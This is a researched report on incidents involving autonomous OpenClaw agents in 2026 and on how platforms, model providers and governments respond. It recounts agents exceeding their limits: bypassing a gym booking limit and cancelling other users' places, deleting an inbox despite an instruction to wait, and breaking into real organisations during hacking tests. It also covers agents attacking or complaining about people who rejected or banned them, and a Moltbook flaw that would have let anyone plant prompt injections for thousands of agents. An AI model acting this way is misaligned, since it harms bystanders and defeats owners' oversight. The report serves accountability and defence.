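The wording of the prompts is a bigger problem than the number of runs. All ten opening messages directed the agent to the site's API or backend, and several mentioned the seven-day limit while asking for regular bookings, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026). Aikido published no comparison with a plain request to book a class. An agent told to examine the server is much more likely to find that the server doesn't enforce the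 limit. The nine-out-of-ten rate therefore applies when a technically minded owner directs the agent to the server, and an ordinary gym member's request might produce a much lower rate.

Aikido also estimated the probability of the model's most likely next step at 16 points in the conversations. The average was 96%, which suggests that the model would usually have made the same choice again from the same point. Differences between runs probably came from the path leading to that point.

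Aikido researcher Oliver Smith offers two explanations. A model's safeguards may react too strongly to explicit improper requests and too weakly to indirect ones, or the model may stop taking the ethical context into account during a long series of tool calls. The five runs in which the agent passed the limit after a single message fit the first explanation better, although one message can trigger many tool calls.

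Before releasing Opus 4.6 in February, Anthropic had noticed a similar tendency. It reported "overly agentic behavior" when the model used a computer, but did not consider this serious enough to affect the release. Aikido tested the model with extended thinking turned off, and its researchers expected more reasoning to produce more refusals. OpenClaw's developers published 168 more versions between the tested release and late August, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. The result fairly describes the model and OpenClaw version tested in the spring, but it is a weak guide to what an owner would see today.

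The site's developers could have prevented both acts with ordinary server-side checks. A person with some technical skill could have exploited the same flaws by hand, but few gym members would go to that trouble for a class. With an agent, exploiting them takes almost no effort, so developers can no longer rely on that trouble to protect a carelessly built site.

### Shorter cases

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had OpenClaw send a digest of relevant news every morning at 5:30. After Boyd gave it access to iMessage at the end of January, it sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and Boyd's wife and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The published account comes from Boyd, but the messages would have left copies on other people's phones, which makes it less likely that Boyd invented the story.

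Boyd described the software as half-baked and "glued together haphazardly". This suggests a programming fault, such as a message loop, at least as much as a bad decision by the model. The phrase used in headlines, "went rogue", could describe either. The difference matters to an owner, who would fix a message loop with a sending limit but a bad decision with an approval rule.

An agent called Tom behaved more like MJ Rathbun. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that Tom wrote and edited Wikipedia articles until editors found out and banned it, and that it then published several blog posts complaining about them. One post objected to questions about whether Tom was "real enough" to have chosen its own subjects. The harm was mostly to the editors, who had to deal with the articles and then became the subject of the complaints. The public posts don't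 show whether Tom's owner suggested them, and Tom may not have been an OpenClaw agent. The case is therefore modest evidence that agents with a blog tend to use it to complain when they have a grievance.

In December 2025, agents in a project called AI Village sent prominent open-source developers unsolicited "acts of kindness". Willison considered these a waste of the developers' time, but much less serious than an attack on someone's reputation.

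Unlike the agents in the other cases, the one that cleared Summer Yue's inbox harmed only its owner and published nothing. The case still belongs here because Yue had told the agent to wait for permission, whereas MJ Rathbun's owner chose to leave it unsupervised. Yue also works on AI safety and had little to gain professionally from admitting the mistake, which makes the account more credible than most owners' stories.

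### No attacker was needed

In these cases, the owners gave their agents real tasks and the means to affect other people, and nothing checked the agents' actions before they took effect. None of the cases, as reported, involved a prompt injection, a malicious skill or a stolen password.

In three of the cases, the agent also met an obstacle. Shambaugh rejected MJ Rathbun's code, Wikipedia's editors banned Tom, and other people were ahead of Bird on the waiting list. A person in such a situation usually knows that some ways around the obstacle are unacceptable, even if nobody has listed them. The agents' instructions encouraged persistence and ruled out few of them. Boyd's agent met no reported obstacle, so this can't be the whole explanation.

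Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that agents may go rogue when they take actions their original instructions didn't explicitly outline. Taken literally, this covers nearly everything useful that an agent does, since people use agents to avoid spelling out every step. Bird, for example, didn't specify how to fill in the booking form. Unlisted steps cause trouble when they can't be undone or when they affect someone who never agreed to them.

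Strangers may have influenced MJ Rathbun even though there was no attacker. The agent had read Moltbook, which may have changed its persona. Vaid's experiments showed that agents can pick up bad conduct from examples that contain no instructions. MJ Rathbun's files are gone, so no one can now trace where the combative lines came from.

News reports such as Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) often group the gym case with the AI companies' disclosures from the same summer, though the cases are only loosely comparable. In Anthropic's incidents, a configuration mistake gave agents in a hacking test access to the live internet, and they broke into three real organisations, according to The Hacker News. Those agents were supposed to be hacking but misunderstood where the test ended. Bird's agent was only booking a gym class, so its choice of method is more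 surprising, although it did far less damage.

### What incident reports leave out

These cases became known partly because they make good stories. A blog post insulting a maintainer will probably attract more readers than an account of an agent sending a client the wrong invoice. Shambaugh was also an unusually capable target, who recognised an OpenClaw agent at once and had a blog and the time to investigate. The gym case went almost unnoticed for over three months even though its owner had published it. There may be many other cases in which the victims don't know that an agent was involved and blame a faulty website or a rude stranger.

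The reported cases can't be turned into a rate, because neither the number of incidents nor the number of agents in use is known. In March, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported more than 40,000 vulnerable installations exposed to the internet. The OpenClaw Foundation's July figure was 4.5 million new agents a week. The rate would differ more than a hundredfold depending on which figure is used, and neither figure measures how many agents were active and able to act in public.

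A case can have many reports and still be poorly confirmed. The AI Incident Database lists two reports of the gym incident, and both go back to Bird. The database appropriately uses "reportedly" in the title and "alleged" beside the names of those involved, but other outlets tend to drop such words when they repeat a story.

Owners also have a reason to blame the agent. Saying that it acted on its own sounds better than admitting that they instructed it or weren't watching, particularly if someone might sue. Some owners also want attention, and an agent that seems to act independently attracts more of it than a person running a script. A cryptocurrency token named after Rathbun appeared within two hours of the story going viral. Shambaugh thought that opportunists unconnected with the owner had probably created it, but the token shows how quickly someone can try to make money from such a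 story.

An agent's own account is not reliable evidence of how much its owner directed it. In a comment about its owner's guidance, MJ Rathbun claimed that it had deployed itself and received instructions from itself, and Shambaugh sensibly gave the comment little weight. A complete log of the owner's messages, the agent's tool calls and every change to its files would answer most of these questions. Ideally someone other than the owner would also hold a copy, because an owner can delete the machine to hide something embarrassing.

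## What platforms and model providers can and cannot control

Platforms and model providers hold records that an agent's owner can't delete, and either can cut off an agent without the owner's consent. No setting in OpenClaw gives outsiders that kind of control. But an agent that relies on a platform is also exposed to the platform's mistakes, and Moltbook made a serious one in its first week.

### A forum that anyone could rewrite

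Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz were browsing Moltbook as ordinary visitors when they found a key to its database in the code the site sent to every browser. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that Supabase, the service hosting the database, expects this key to be public and relies on separate rules to limit which records each visitor can read or change. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so anyone with the key had administrator access. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

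Moltbook's database held 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. Some of the private conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts. Moltbook replaced its own tokens before it reopened on 3 February, but only the account holders and OpenAI could cancel the OpenAI keys.

Wiz also found only about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and concluded that the site was largely people running fleets of bots. The average doesn't establish that, because a few people with scripts could have registered most of the agents while the typical owner had just one. But it does show that registrations are a poor guide to the number of people involved.

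Write access to the database was more dangerous than the leak, because editing one popular post would change what every agent read when it next opened that post, while a stolen email address reveals something about only one person. The edited post would keep its original author's name and upvotes, so readers would have no reason to suspect it and a filter based on account reputation would have no basis for flagging it. An attacker with no followers could have put a prompt injection in front of thousands of agents. Wiz confirmed the flaw by changing a live post into a harmless test message.

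Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and reported the details 18 minutes later. By 23:29 Moltbook had closed off the tables containing tokens and owners' email addresses. More than an hour after that, Wiz discovered that strangers could still edit posts, and Moltbook blocked this at 00:44. The last fix came at 01:00, just under three hours after the report. This was fast for a new site, though Moltbook needed several attempts and Wiz's help.

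Wiz doesn't report that anyone else altered posts, but says the flaw casts doubt on all posts, votes and reputation scores from the period when the database was open. The independent researcher Jameson O'Reilly had also found the flaw, which 404 Media reported. Repairing the database could not remove any planted sentence that an agent had already copied into its memory file on the owner's computer.

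### What a claim post and a puzzle prove

Moltbook's first identity check was the owner's post on X, known as the "claim". The post is evidence that whoever controlled the X account at that moment agreed to link it to the agent. It doesn't show who has used the agent's token since then. While the database was open, anyone could have taken the token of a properly claimed agent. Wiz also found the codes used for claiming agents in that database.

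A claim post is also only as reliable as X's checks on who opens an account. If a script can run an X account, that account can claim an agent without a person paying attention to either. By Moltbook's own count, only about 7% of its registered agents had a verified human owner in June.

In February 2026 Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for a language model, whereas an ordinary CAPTCHA is easy for people and hard for programs. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes the test in the instructions for its own agents. After an agent submits a post or comment, the site may return an arithmetic word problem with obscured text. The agent has five minutes to answer, and the site suspends an account that fails ten times.

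A correct answer to the puzzle is good evidence that a model took part, but it is no evidence of who wrote the post, since a person can write one by hand and have a model solve the puzzle. Nor is it evidence of who directs the agent or whether the agent's purpose is honest. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) define their goal as verifying "language model participation" and accept that a malicious agent can pass, just as a malicious person can pass a CAPTCHA.

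Xu and Li say such a test is meant to make abuse more expensive. A simple script can submit junk almost for free, while a model uses tokens on every puzzle. They built 100 reading puzzles, each with a passage of 591 to 1,090 words, and gave them to eight models and two simple scripts. The models answered 772 of 800 correctly (96.5%), using an average of 1,647 tokens. The better script got 21% right and the other 4%.

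These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of Moltbook's ten-failure limit, assuming its puzzles are equally hard and failures count cumulatively. The better script would pass fewer than three puzzles, on average, before its tenth failure, and a typical model would pass about 276. The limit would therefore be very effective against crude scripts, but it would also eventually suspend honest agents that post a lot, unless Moltbook counts only consecutive failures or clears old ones.

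Moltbook briefly suspended at least one apparently genuine agent for failing a puzzle. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes the account, eudaemon_0, which wrote 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days, with timing that strongly suggests automation. The paper also notes that an agent built to a safer design eudaemon_0 had described, using disposable agents, couldn't answer a puzzle delivered through the site's content. Passing the check requires an agent to act on text from a website, which defences against prompt injection are meant to prevent.

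Solving the puzzles may also take too few tokens to deter attackers. Solving one of Xu and Li's puzzles for each of the 4,999 posts in January's one-minute flood would have taken about 8.2 million tokens, roughly four times what a single OpenClaw agent wasted in one night by repeating a failed task. Moltbook's puzzles are shorter and probably take fewer tokens. *When Agents Talk* places the flood before Moltbook introduced its reverse CAPTCHA, so the flood is not evidence of whether the puzzle would have stopped it.

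Xu and Li also tested whether a site can recognise agents by how they browse. They recorded visits to a mock shop by 12 people, several scripts and three kinds of agent, and trained four classifiers on details such as timing and scrolling. The classifiers' average accuracy was 95.8%. All the mistakes were confusions between scripts and agents, and two of the classifiers mistook about 13% of script visits for agent visits. The tests used new shopping tasks but the same agent programs as the training data, so accuracy might be much lower for an unfamiliar program. Even a perfect classifier would not reveal whose instructions an agent was following.

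### What changed under Meta

Meta's purchase in March gave Moltbook a large company's resources. Meta said it was hiring Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr (Fortune, 2026). Within days, Moltbook had new terms of service that, according to Digital Today, make users fully responsible for what their agents do and set a minimum age of 13. Moltbook also reportedly cancelled every agent's key, so owners had to accept the terms and pass a human check before reconnecting.

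The new terms warn owners but cannot stop an agent from posting. Cancelling the keys probably did more for oversight, at least briefly, because agents whose owners had forgotten them would have stayed disconnected. A platform could require owners to renew their keys every few months. This would disconnect agents that nobody was looking after, although it would inconvenience owners and would not show whether they read their agents' posts.

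### Rate limits need a limit on accounts

A rate limit caps how often an account can act. It applies regardless of content, so hostile text can't bypass it. With a limit of one post every half hour, the two accounts behind January's 7,179 flood posts could have made at most 96 posts a day between them.

But according to Wiz, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, because registration had no rate limit either. An owner with 88 agents, the average at the time, could publish 4,224 posts a day under the same half-hour rule. The limit would have to apply to all of one owner's agents together, so it depends on the identity checks to establish which agents share an owner.

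Moltbook still allowed very heavy use after it reopened on 3 February. Li found that one account, ClaudeOpenBot, wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours on 5 February, typically 2.2 seconds apart, so any comment limit in force that day was too loose to restrain it.

Li credits the platform's intervention with ending the activity of four other accounts, whose share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. The fall alone doesn't establish the cause, since whoever ran the accounts may have stopped. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the dates, because the 0.5% figure covers 5 to 10 February, yet nearly all of the four accounts' comments date from 5 February.

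A strict posting limit also restricts legitimate users. An agent that answers questions in a busy support forum may need to post more often than a spammer, and a limit set for the forum's typical user would stop it. Platforms can raise the limit for accounts with a good record, though this makes an established account more valuable to steal.

### Automated accounts on general platforms

Most people who encounter an agent will do so on a platform built for people. Such a platform can require automated accounts to be labelled, to register and use its official programming interface, or to pass a check at sign-up. It can also remove accounts that break its rules. Labels help readers, but the account's owner usually has to apply them. Registration gives the platform more control, because the platform issues the access key and can withdraw it. An agent that uses the ordinary website through a browser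 needs no key, so the platform must first detect it.

*Social Media Bot Policies* (2024) tested enforcement by creating automated accounts and posting AI-generated content on several platforms.

| Platform | Rule or check at the time | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| X | Banned automation outside its official interface | No action against the account or its post |
| Mastodon | Offered a label for bot accounts | Moderators did not flag the unlabelled account |
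| Reddit | No rule that the test broke | A script could post AI-generated content |
| TikTok | CAPTCHA and mobile app needed to sign up | More CAPTCHAs than on any other platform |
| Facebook | CAPTCHA at sign-up | One of only two platforms with this check |
| LinkedIn | Asked for details such as employer or school | No CAPTCHA at sign-up |

The results on X and Mastodon show that platforms do not always enforce their rules. They are weaker evidence of how often platforms catch bots, because a quiet test account gives moderators little to notice. An account that posted hundreds of times a day might have been removed. The tests also predate OpenClaw, and platforms have had two years to change their rules and detection. CAPTCHAs in particular have become less effective, because they rely on tasks that are hard for programs, and current models can do many of them.

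Volunteers enforced the rules against Tom on Wikipedia and MJ Rathbun on GitHub. A small community can write a rule that suits its own work, for example by accepting code from agents but keeping easy tasks for newcomers. But the volunteers have to read each contribution and work out what sent it, and the agent may complain about them.

### What a model provider can see

A model provider can more easily notice what an agent is about to do than a platform can. The provider receives much of the context behind the agent's next step in each prompt, while a forum receives only the finished post. The provider can train its model to refuse harmful requests, scan usage for patterns of abuse, and suspend accounts.

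Refusals work best when the harm is visible in the request. A request for a message that steals passwords gives the model a clear reason to decline, but the owner in the Melbourne gym case only wanted a better place on a waiting list. Usage monitoring can reveal patterns that no single request shows. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. This is evidence that monitoring catches some campaigns, but outsiders cannot tell how many it misses.

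The updated policy took effect on 12 November. It combines older rules into one section on deceptive campaigns, which covers hiding who is behind a message, amplifying content through fake accounts, and building tools for influence operations. An owner who runs fifty agents posing as independent customers would clearly break these rules, but they would not obviously apply to an agent that insults somebody while posting openly under its own name.

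Monitoring also intrudes on the family's privacy, because a provider would have to examine prompts containing their mail to learn whether the parent's agent is misusing the school inbox. A mistaken suspension would stop harmless jobs along with the suspicious one, and the parent might find out only after missing a message about a school trip.

### The restrictions on OpenClaw

In early 2026, providers showed that they could quickly cut off a whole agent framework. The dispute was over how owners paid. Many OpenClaw owners connected their agents to Claude subscriptions, which cost a fixed monthly fee. They did this through OAuth, a login method that lets a program use an account without holding its password. The alternative was to use an API key, which is billed by use and can cost far more for an agent that runs all day.

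The Chinese news report *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes how Anthropic restricted the use of its subscriptions with third-party agents. Early in the year, Anthropic changed a setting on its servers, and OpenClaw and several similar tools suddenly stopped working with subscriptions. In mid-February it revised its terms to restrict subscription logins to its own products, and on 4 April it announced a general ban on their use by third-party agents. It said these workloads put "outsized strain" on its infrastructure. In June it announced a separate monthly allowance for agents, then suspended the plan two hours later.

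OpenClaw owners could still use Claude after April, but Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole* explains that their use now counted as "extra usage", billed separately from the subscription. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page for Claude Code tells developers to use API keys and forbids them from routing requests through their users' subscriptions. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce this without notice.

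Google went further and suspended some people's accounts. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users discuss bans for using OpenClaw through a login meant for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The thread also includes an announcement that Google was automatically restoring all affected accounts, though a later reply quotes terms under which the same use remained a violation. Evidently, Google could impose the bans easily but reversed them because they were unpopular.

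Anthropic said it imposed the restrictions because of capacity, so they are poor evidence about safety. They could have made some agents less safe. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026), OpenAI kept its subscriptions open to such agents, so owners could switch to OpenAI. Others may have chosen cheaper models. Shan and colleagues' test suggests that an owner who switched from Claude Opus 4.6 to DeepSeek V3.2 to save money would have lost a good deal of protection. The number of owners who did so is unknown. Higher prices would also have led some owners to run their agents less often, which reduces exposure with any model.

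Owners can easily switch models, which limits every measure a provider can take. MJ Rathbun's owner moved the agent between models from different companies, so no single company could see everything it did. One provider might receive the prompt in which an agent reads an angry comment, while a competitor receives the prompt in which it writes the reply. If the owner runs an open-weight model at home, no provider receives either prompt. The developer of such a model can train it before release to refuse certain requests, but can't withdraw downloaded copies or suspend the people using them.

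Providers could detect more misuse by sharing information about abusive customers. This would help against an operator whom one company had already banned, but a mistaken ban at one company could also lead others to reject an innocent owner.

### Tying an agent to its owner

Several proposals try to establish who is responsible for an agent, whatever model it runs. People prove who they are with a fingerprint, a phone or a password, each of which leads back to a single person. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent has no equivalent, because its files and keys can exist on two machines at once and a website can't tell which copy is the original. The paper therefore surveys schemes that tie the agent to somebody who can't be copied. One keeps a registry that records an owner for every identity. Another uses credentials that name both the agent and its owner, so that an investigator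 can trace an action back to a person or organisation.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such a credential should identify the agent, list what the agent may do, expire after a set time, and be impossible for the agent to pass on. The parent's agent might carry one that names the parent and lets the agent read one mail folder and message one Telegram chat until the end of the school year. A forum that received this credential would refuse a post from the agent, because posting is not on the list.

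This would limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but it would not reveal the hijacking. A hostile email could still make the agent a confused deputy by getting it to send a false message to the permitted Telegram chat, and the credential would be valid.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil and Al Kafi, 2026) proposes four layers of identity: a fingerprint of the model, a fingerprint of the agent's behaviour over time, a cryptographic identifier, and a record of delegation that binds the agent's actions to an accountable person. The first two fit OpenClaw poorly because owners can change the model at any time and the agent's behaviour changes as its memory grows, so an honest agent might soon stop matching its own fingerprints. The record of delegation is more useful because it can stay the same through these changes.

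Xu and Li describe a system, already working on the web, in which an agent's operator signs each request and the website checks the signature against a registered public key. A valid signature shows which operator is behind the request, but a simple script could send the same signed request without a model. A forum that wants to know both who is responsible and whether a model took part therefore needs a signature to identify the operator and a puzzle to test for the model.

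Open-source agents make these schemes harder to enforce. The Singapore document suggests having cloud platforms tie credentials to a trusted environment, so that a stolen credential won't work elsewhere. But many OpenClaw agents run on home computers, where the owner controls the environment and can alter the software. The issuer would need a way to withdraw credentials, and websites would have to turn away agents without them. Sites that did this early would lose visitors to sites that still admitted those agents.

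Identity records also give attackers a new target. Moltbook collected email addresses and claim codes to connect agents with owners, then left them where anyone could read them. A registry holding the legal name of every agent's owner would be a more attractive target than Moltbook's database was. It would also expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone whose agent posts about an illness. A platform could avoid holding names by accepting proof from a trusted third party that a responsible person exists. The third party would still have to keep the names safe, and would disclose them only under agreed conditions.

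### After an account is gone

A platform can delete an agent's account, but the software keeps running on somebody else's computer. The agent keeps its files and its other accounts, and it can look for somewhere else to post at its next scheduled check. Tom, for example, went from Wikipedia to its own blog. In August 2026, Rheingold (2026) shared the welcome text of 1F916, a public forum for agents with no logins and "no human in the identity loop". According to the text, people can also post by hand. Anyone who holds a cryptographic key can take part, including an agent banned from Moltbook.

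Bans are still useful because a complaint on an obscure blog reaches fewer people than one on a busy platform. An agent that moves to a new site loses its followers and reputation, and its owner may have to spend time or money rebuilding them. In the Northeastern trial, a suspension kept Ash's false accusation off Moltbook but didn't stop the emails to Ash's contacts.

Model providers can do more by cutting off access, since an agent can't decide on its next step without a model. The agent stops until its owner connects another model, which may take minutes for someone with a second account and much longer for someone who set up the agent by following a guide. Most owners aren't trying to evade anyone, and a suspension with a clear explanation may be their first sign that the agent has been misbehaving. They can then correct its instructions or switch it off.

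Platforms also have more control over harms that need their audience, such as spam, insults and false rumours. Removing an account or showing its posts to fewer readers directly reduces these harms. Platforms have less control over theft, which does not need an audience. If a forum post persuades the parent's agent to send the family's mail to a private server, the forum's operators see only that an agent read a page and left. They can delete the post to protect later readers, but they cannot retrieve the mail.

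## Government measures and legal responsibility

Governments have powers that platforms lack, such as fining companies, ordering government staff to remove a program, and letting victims claim compensation in court. In 2026, though, they mostly issued advice about OpenClaw. A warning describes a danger and carries no penalty. A ban on use within government binds government staff. A technical standard tells developers or users how to do something safely, but is compulsory only if a law or contract requires it. A binding duty, such as the duty to pay for damage caused by carelessness, applies even to people who never agreed to it.

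A parent who runs an agent at home can ignore a warning or a voluntary standard without breaking the law, and a ban in government offices doesn't apply to the family computer. Only binding legal duties apply to that parent, and few of them were written with home agents in mind.

### China's warnings and workplace limits

On 10 March 2026, China's national emergency response team for computer networks, CNCERT, issued an alert about OpenClaw's "extremely fragile" default settings. Downloads were surging, and the major Chinese cloud platforms all offered one-click installation, according to China Daily (2026). The Hacker News reported that CNCERT also warned about prompt injection through web pages.

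Around the same time, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that some had to disclose existing installations so they could be checked for security and possibly removed. According to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), the restrictions also covered some employees' personal phones if they used the company's network. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the notices. Some recipients apparently faced a ban and others a strong warning, so headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* are a little too definite.

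Meanwhile, local authorities were subsidising private companies that adopted the software, as The Daily Perspective's *China rushes to contain OpenClaw* (2026) reports. Support for the industry continued in July, when the city of Wuhan published draft measures to promote agents and smart devices, according to the law firm digest Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). A city that wants new companies can encourage agents while a state bank forbids them, because the bank has far more to lose from an agent that leaks data than a start-up does.

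The official advice soon became more practical. On 11 March a vulnerability database under the industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts". According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026), these include using official updates, limiting exposure to the internet and granting minimal permissions. The Chinese text in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* varies the advice by use, telling offices to put the agent on a separate part of the network and keep complete logs, and programmers to run it in a virtual machine or sandbox and require human approval for important operations. Huanqiu also carried a separate warning to factories, which includes the risk that an agent could misunderstand an instruction and publish confidential production data on the internet, even without an attacker.

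CNCERT and an industry association followed on 22 March with guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). The guidelines advise ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or virtual machine (Newsgd, *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers*). This is sound advice for the parent with the school inbox, but it is not mandatory.

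On 8 May, three national authorities issued a broader policy, which Xinhua calls implementation guidelines for agents. One clause, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, separates decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. Users must keep the final say. The clause does not assign particular actions to these groups, so it leaves open whether an agent may publish a post overnight when the user has given it only a general instruction to be active.

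The same policy allows regulators to require filing, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors. For entertainment and office work, it relies on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A home assistant would presumably fall under these lighter rules, and open-source software would be hard to recall anyway.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has turned some of this into technical guidance. From 31 March to 15 April it consulted on a draft for "openclaw-type" agents, listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents*. On 1 July it released what appears to be the final version, whose title refers to agents in general. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes it as support for individuals and organisations at every stage from assessing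 an agent to decommissioning it. According to Digital Policy Alert, TC260 then consulted until 12 August on another draft, about the security of interactions between agents. That draft is more relevant to forums where agents read each other's posts.

### American standards

The American government has concentrated on standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2026 the center asked for information on how to secure agents and measure their security, as ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports. On 17 February it launched a wider programme, which NIST describes in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*.

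NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) consists of industry-led standards, community-maintained open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. It provides for "voluntary guidelines" to inform the industry's own standards, so it creates no duty for anyone. NIST began by consulting, taking comments on agent security until 9 March and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation until 2 April. It also planned to start listening sessions in April on barriers to adoption in particular sectors.

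The security company Akto interprets the identity work as an attempt to extend existing company login standards to agents, treating each agent as software with its own identity rather than as an extension of its user. A mail service could then distinguish the parent's agent from the parent and give the agent fewer permissions. Few owners will read such a standard, but it could still affect them if OpenClaw's developers build it into an update. That may protect home users more than a warning they never see.

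### Warnings in Europe and Asia

The Dutch data protection authority warned about OpenClaw on 12 February, almost a month before CNCERT did. In answers to parliament on 29 April, state secretary Aerdts (2026) repeated the authority's advice to be very cautious with such experimental agents and to keep them off systems that hold private or confidential data. Sandboxing does not remove another risk Aerdts named, that it may become unclear who is responsible for what an agent does.

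British regulators took longer to treat the matter as urgent. After the Dutch warning, the head of the UK's data protection authority still regarded agents as a future concern, according to MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*. By 8 October, an official there, Richard Nevinson, was saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as quoted in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). On 16 November, the heads of the four regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications wrote to ministers about personal AI agents. According to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, they hold that existing law applies and that firms must meet their obligations before a launch. This approach suits a company releasing a product, but OpenClaw is free software that a person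 downloads and sets up alone, so there may be no British launch for a regulator to examine.

Singapore has published some of the most detailed advice. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, recommends using several agents with narrow roles over one general-purpose agent, and keeping the off switch and logs where the agent can't change them. It then advises owners to test the controls with requests that should fail. For example, if told to "clean up the folder", the agent should show what it plans to delete and wait. IMDA also advises testing long tasks, like the one during which Summer Yue's agent lost its instruction to wait.

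The country's Cyber Security Agency turned the case study into shorter lists for individuals and organisations in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026). The advisory tells organisations to rebuild the agent from a copy known to be clean after a break-in, and to repair its memory too. A restart alone would leave a planted instruction in place. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) told its staff and students that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had also issued a statement on OpenClaw.

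### Duties that already bind someone

The EU's AI Act is binding, and Aerdts explained to parliament how it applies to autonomous assistants. If an assistant is used in a high-risk field, such as grading pupils, its provider must assess and reduce the risks, and a person must be able to monitor and stop it. If an assistant is designed to deal with people directly, for instance by sending emails or posting comments by itself, the provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The companies behind the most capable models must also assess and limit large-scale risks, which can include risks from a model's autonomy.

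A second European law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks, including those from fake accounts and bots. Aerdts thought regulators might have to use this law to deal with agents on such platforms.

These duties fall mainly on companies. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users. European data protection law has a similar exemption for household activity, but the EU's highest court ruled in Lindqvist (2003) that this exemption does not cover publishing other people's details on the open internet. A parent whose agent sorts school emails is therefore probably exempt, but probably not if the agent posts another child's name and school on a public forum.

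Regulators have so far aimed enforcement at larger targets. The European Commission's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after agents being tested broke into outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report, the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. According to Merits & Tree, China's internet regulator announced in July that it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke its rules. But that campaign covered AI applications in general.

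### Who might have to pay

When an agent harms someone, the victim's main legal option is often to claim compensation. China's Supreme People's Court issued national guidance on such claims on 7 September. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the general rule is liability for fault, so the victim usually has to show that the defendant intended the harm or was careless. Courts should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what precautions the parties took, and how well each could foresee and control the risk. The AI cannot be liable. The guidance tells Chinese courts how to apply existing law and has no force elsewhere, while American courts apply state law case by case. The factors in the guidance are still useful for comparing the people who might be responsible for an OpenClaw agent.

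**The owner** usually has the most control, because owners choose an agent's permissions and instructions and can switch it off. After a year of official warnings, they can hardly claim that a harmful post or leaked password was unforeseeable. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* similarly argues that as incidents caused by agents come to look foreseeable, people will expect companies that use agents to have reasonable safeguards.

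An owner's best defence is that they may foresee trouble in general without foreseeing the particular act. The owner in the Melbourne gym case asked to move up a waiting list and could say that nobody would expect the agent to cancel a stranger's place. This defence is weaker for MJ Rathbun's owner, who told the agent to answer people by itself and let it continue for six days after complaints.

The owner's intent also matters. Under the Chinese guidance, users who deliberately prompt an AI to produce content that infringes other people's rights may be liable, according to CADE's *China's Supreme People's Court issues AI-generated content guidelines*. Zhao adds that serious cases of AI-enabled defamation can lead to criminal liability. If MJ Rathbun's owner ordered the attack on Scott Shambaugh, that would be the kind of conduct the guidance describes. If the owner only failed to supervise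 the agent, a claimant would have to argue that the owner was careless.

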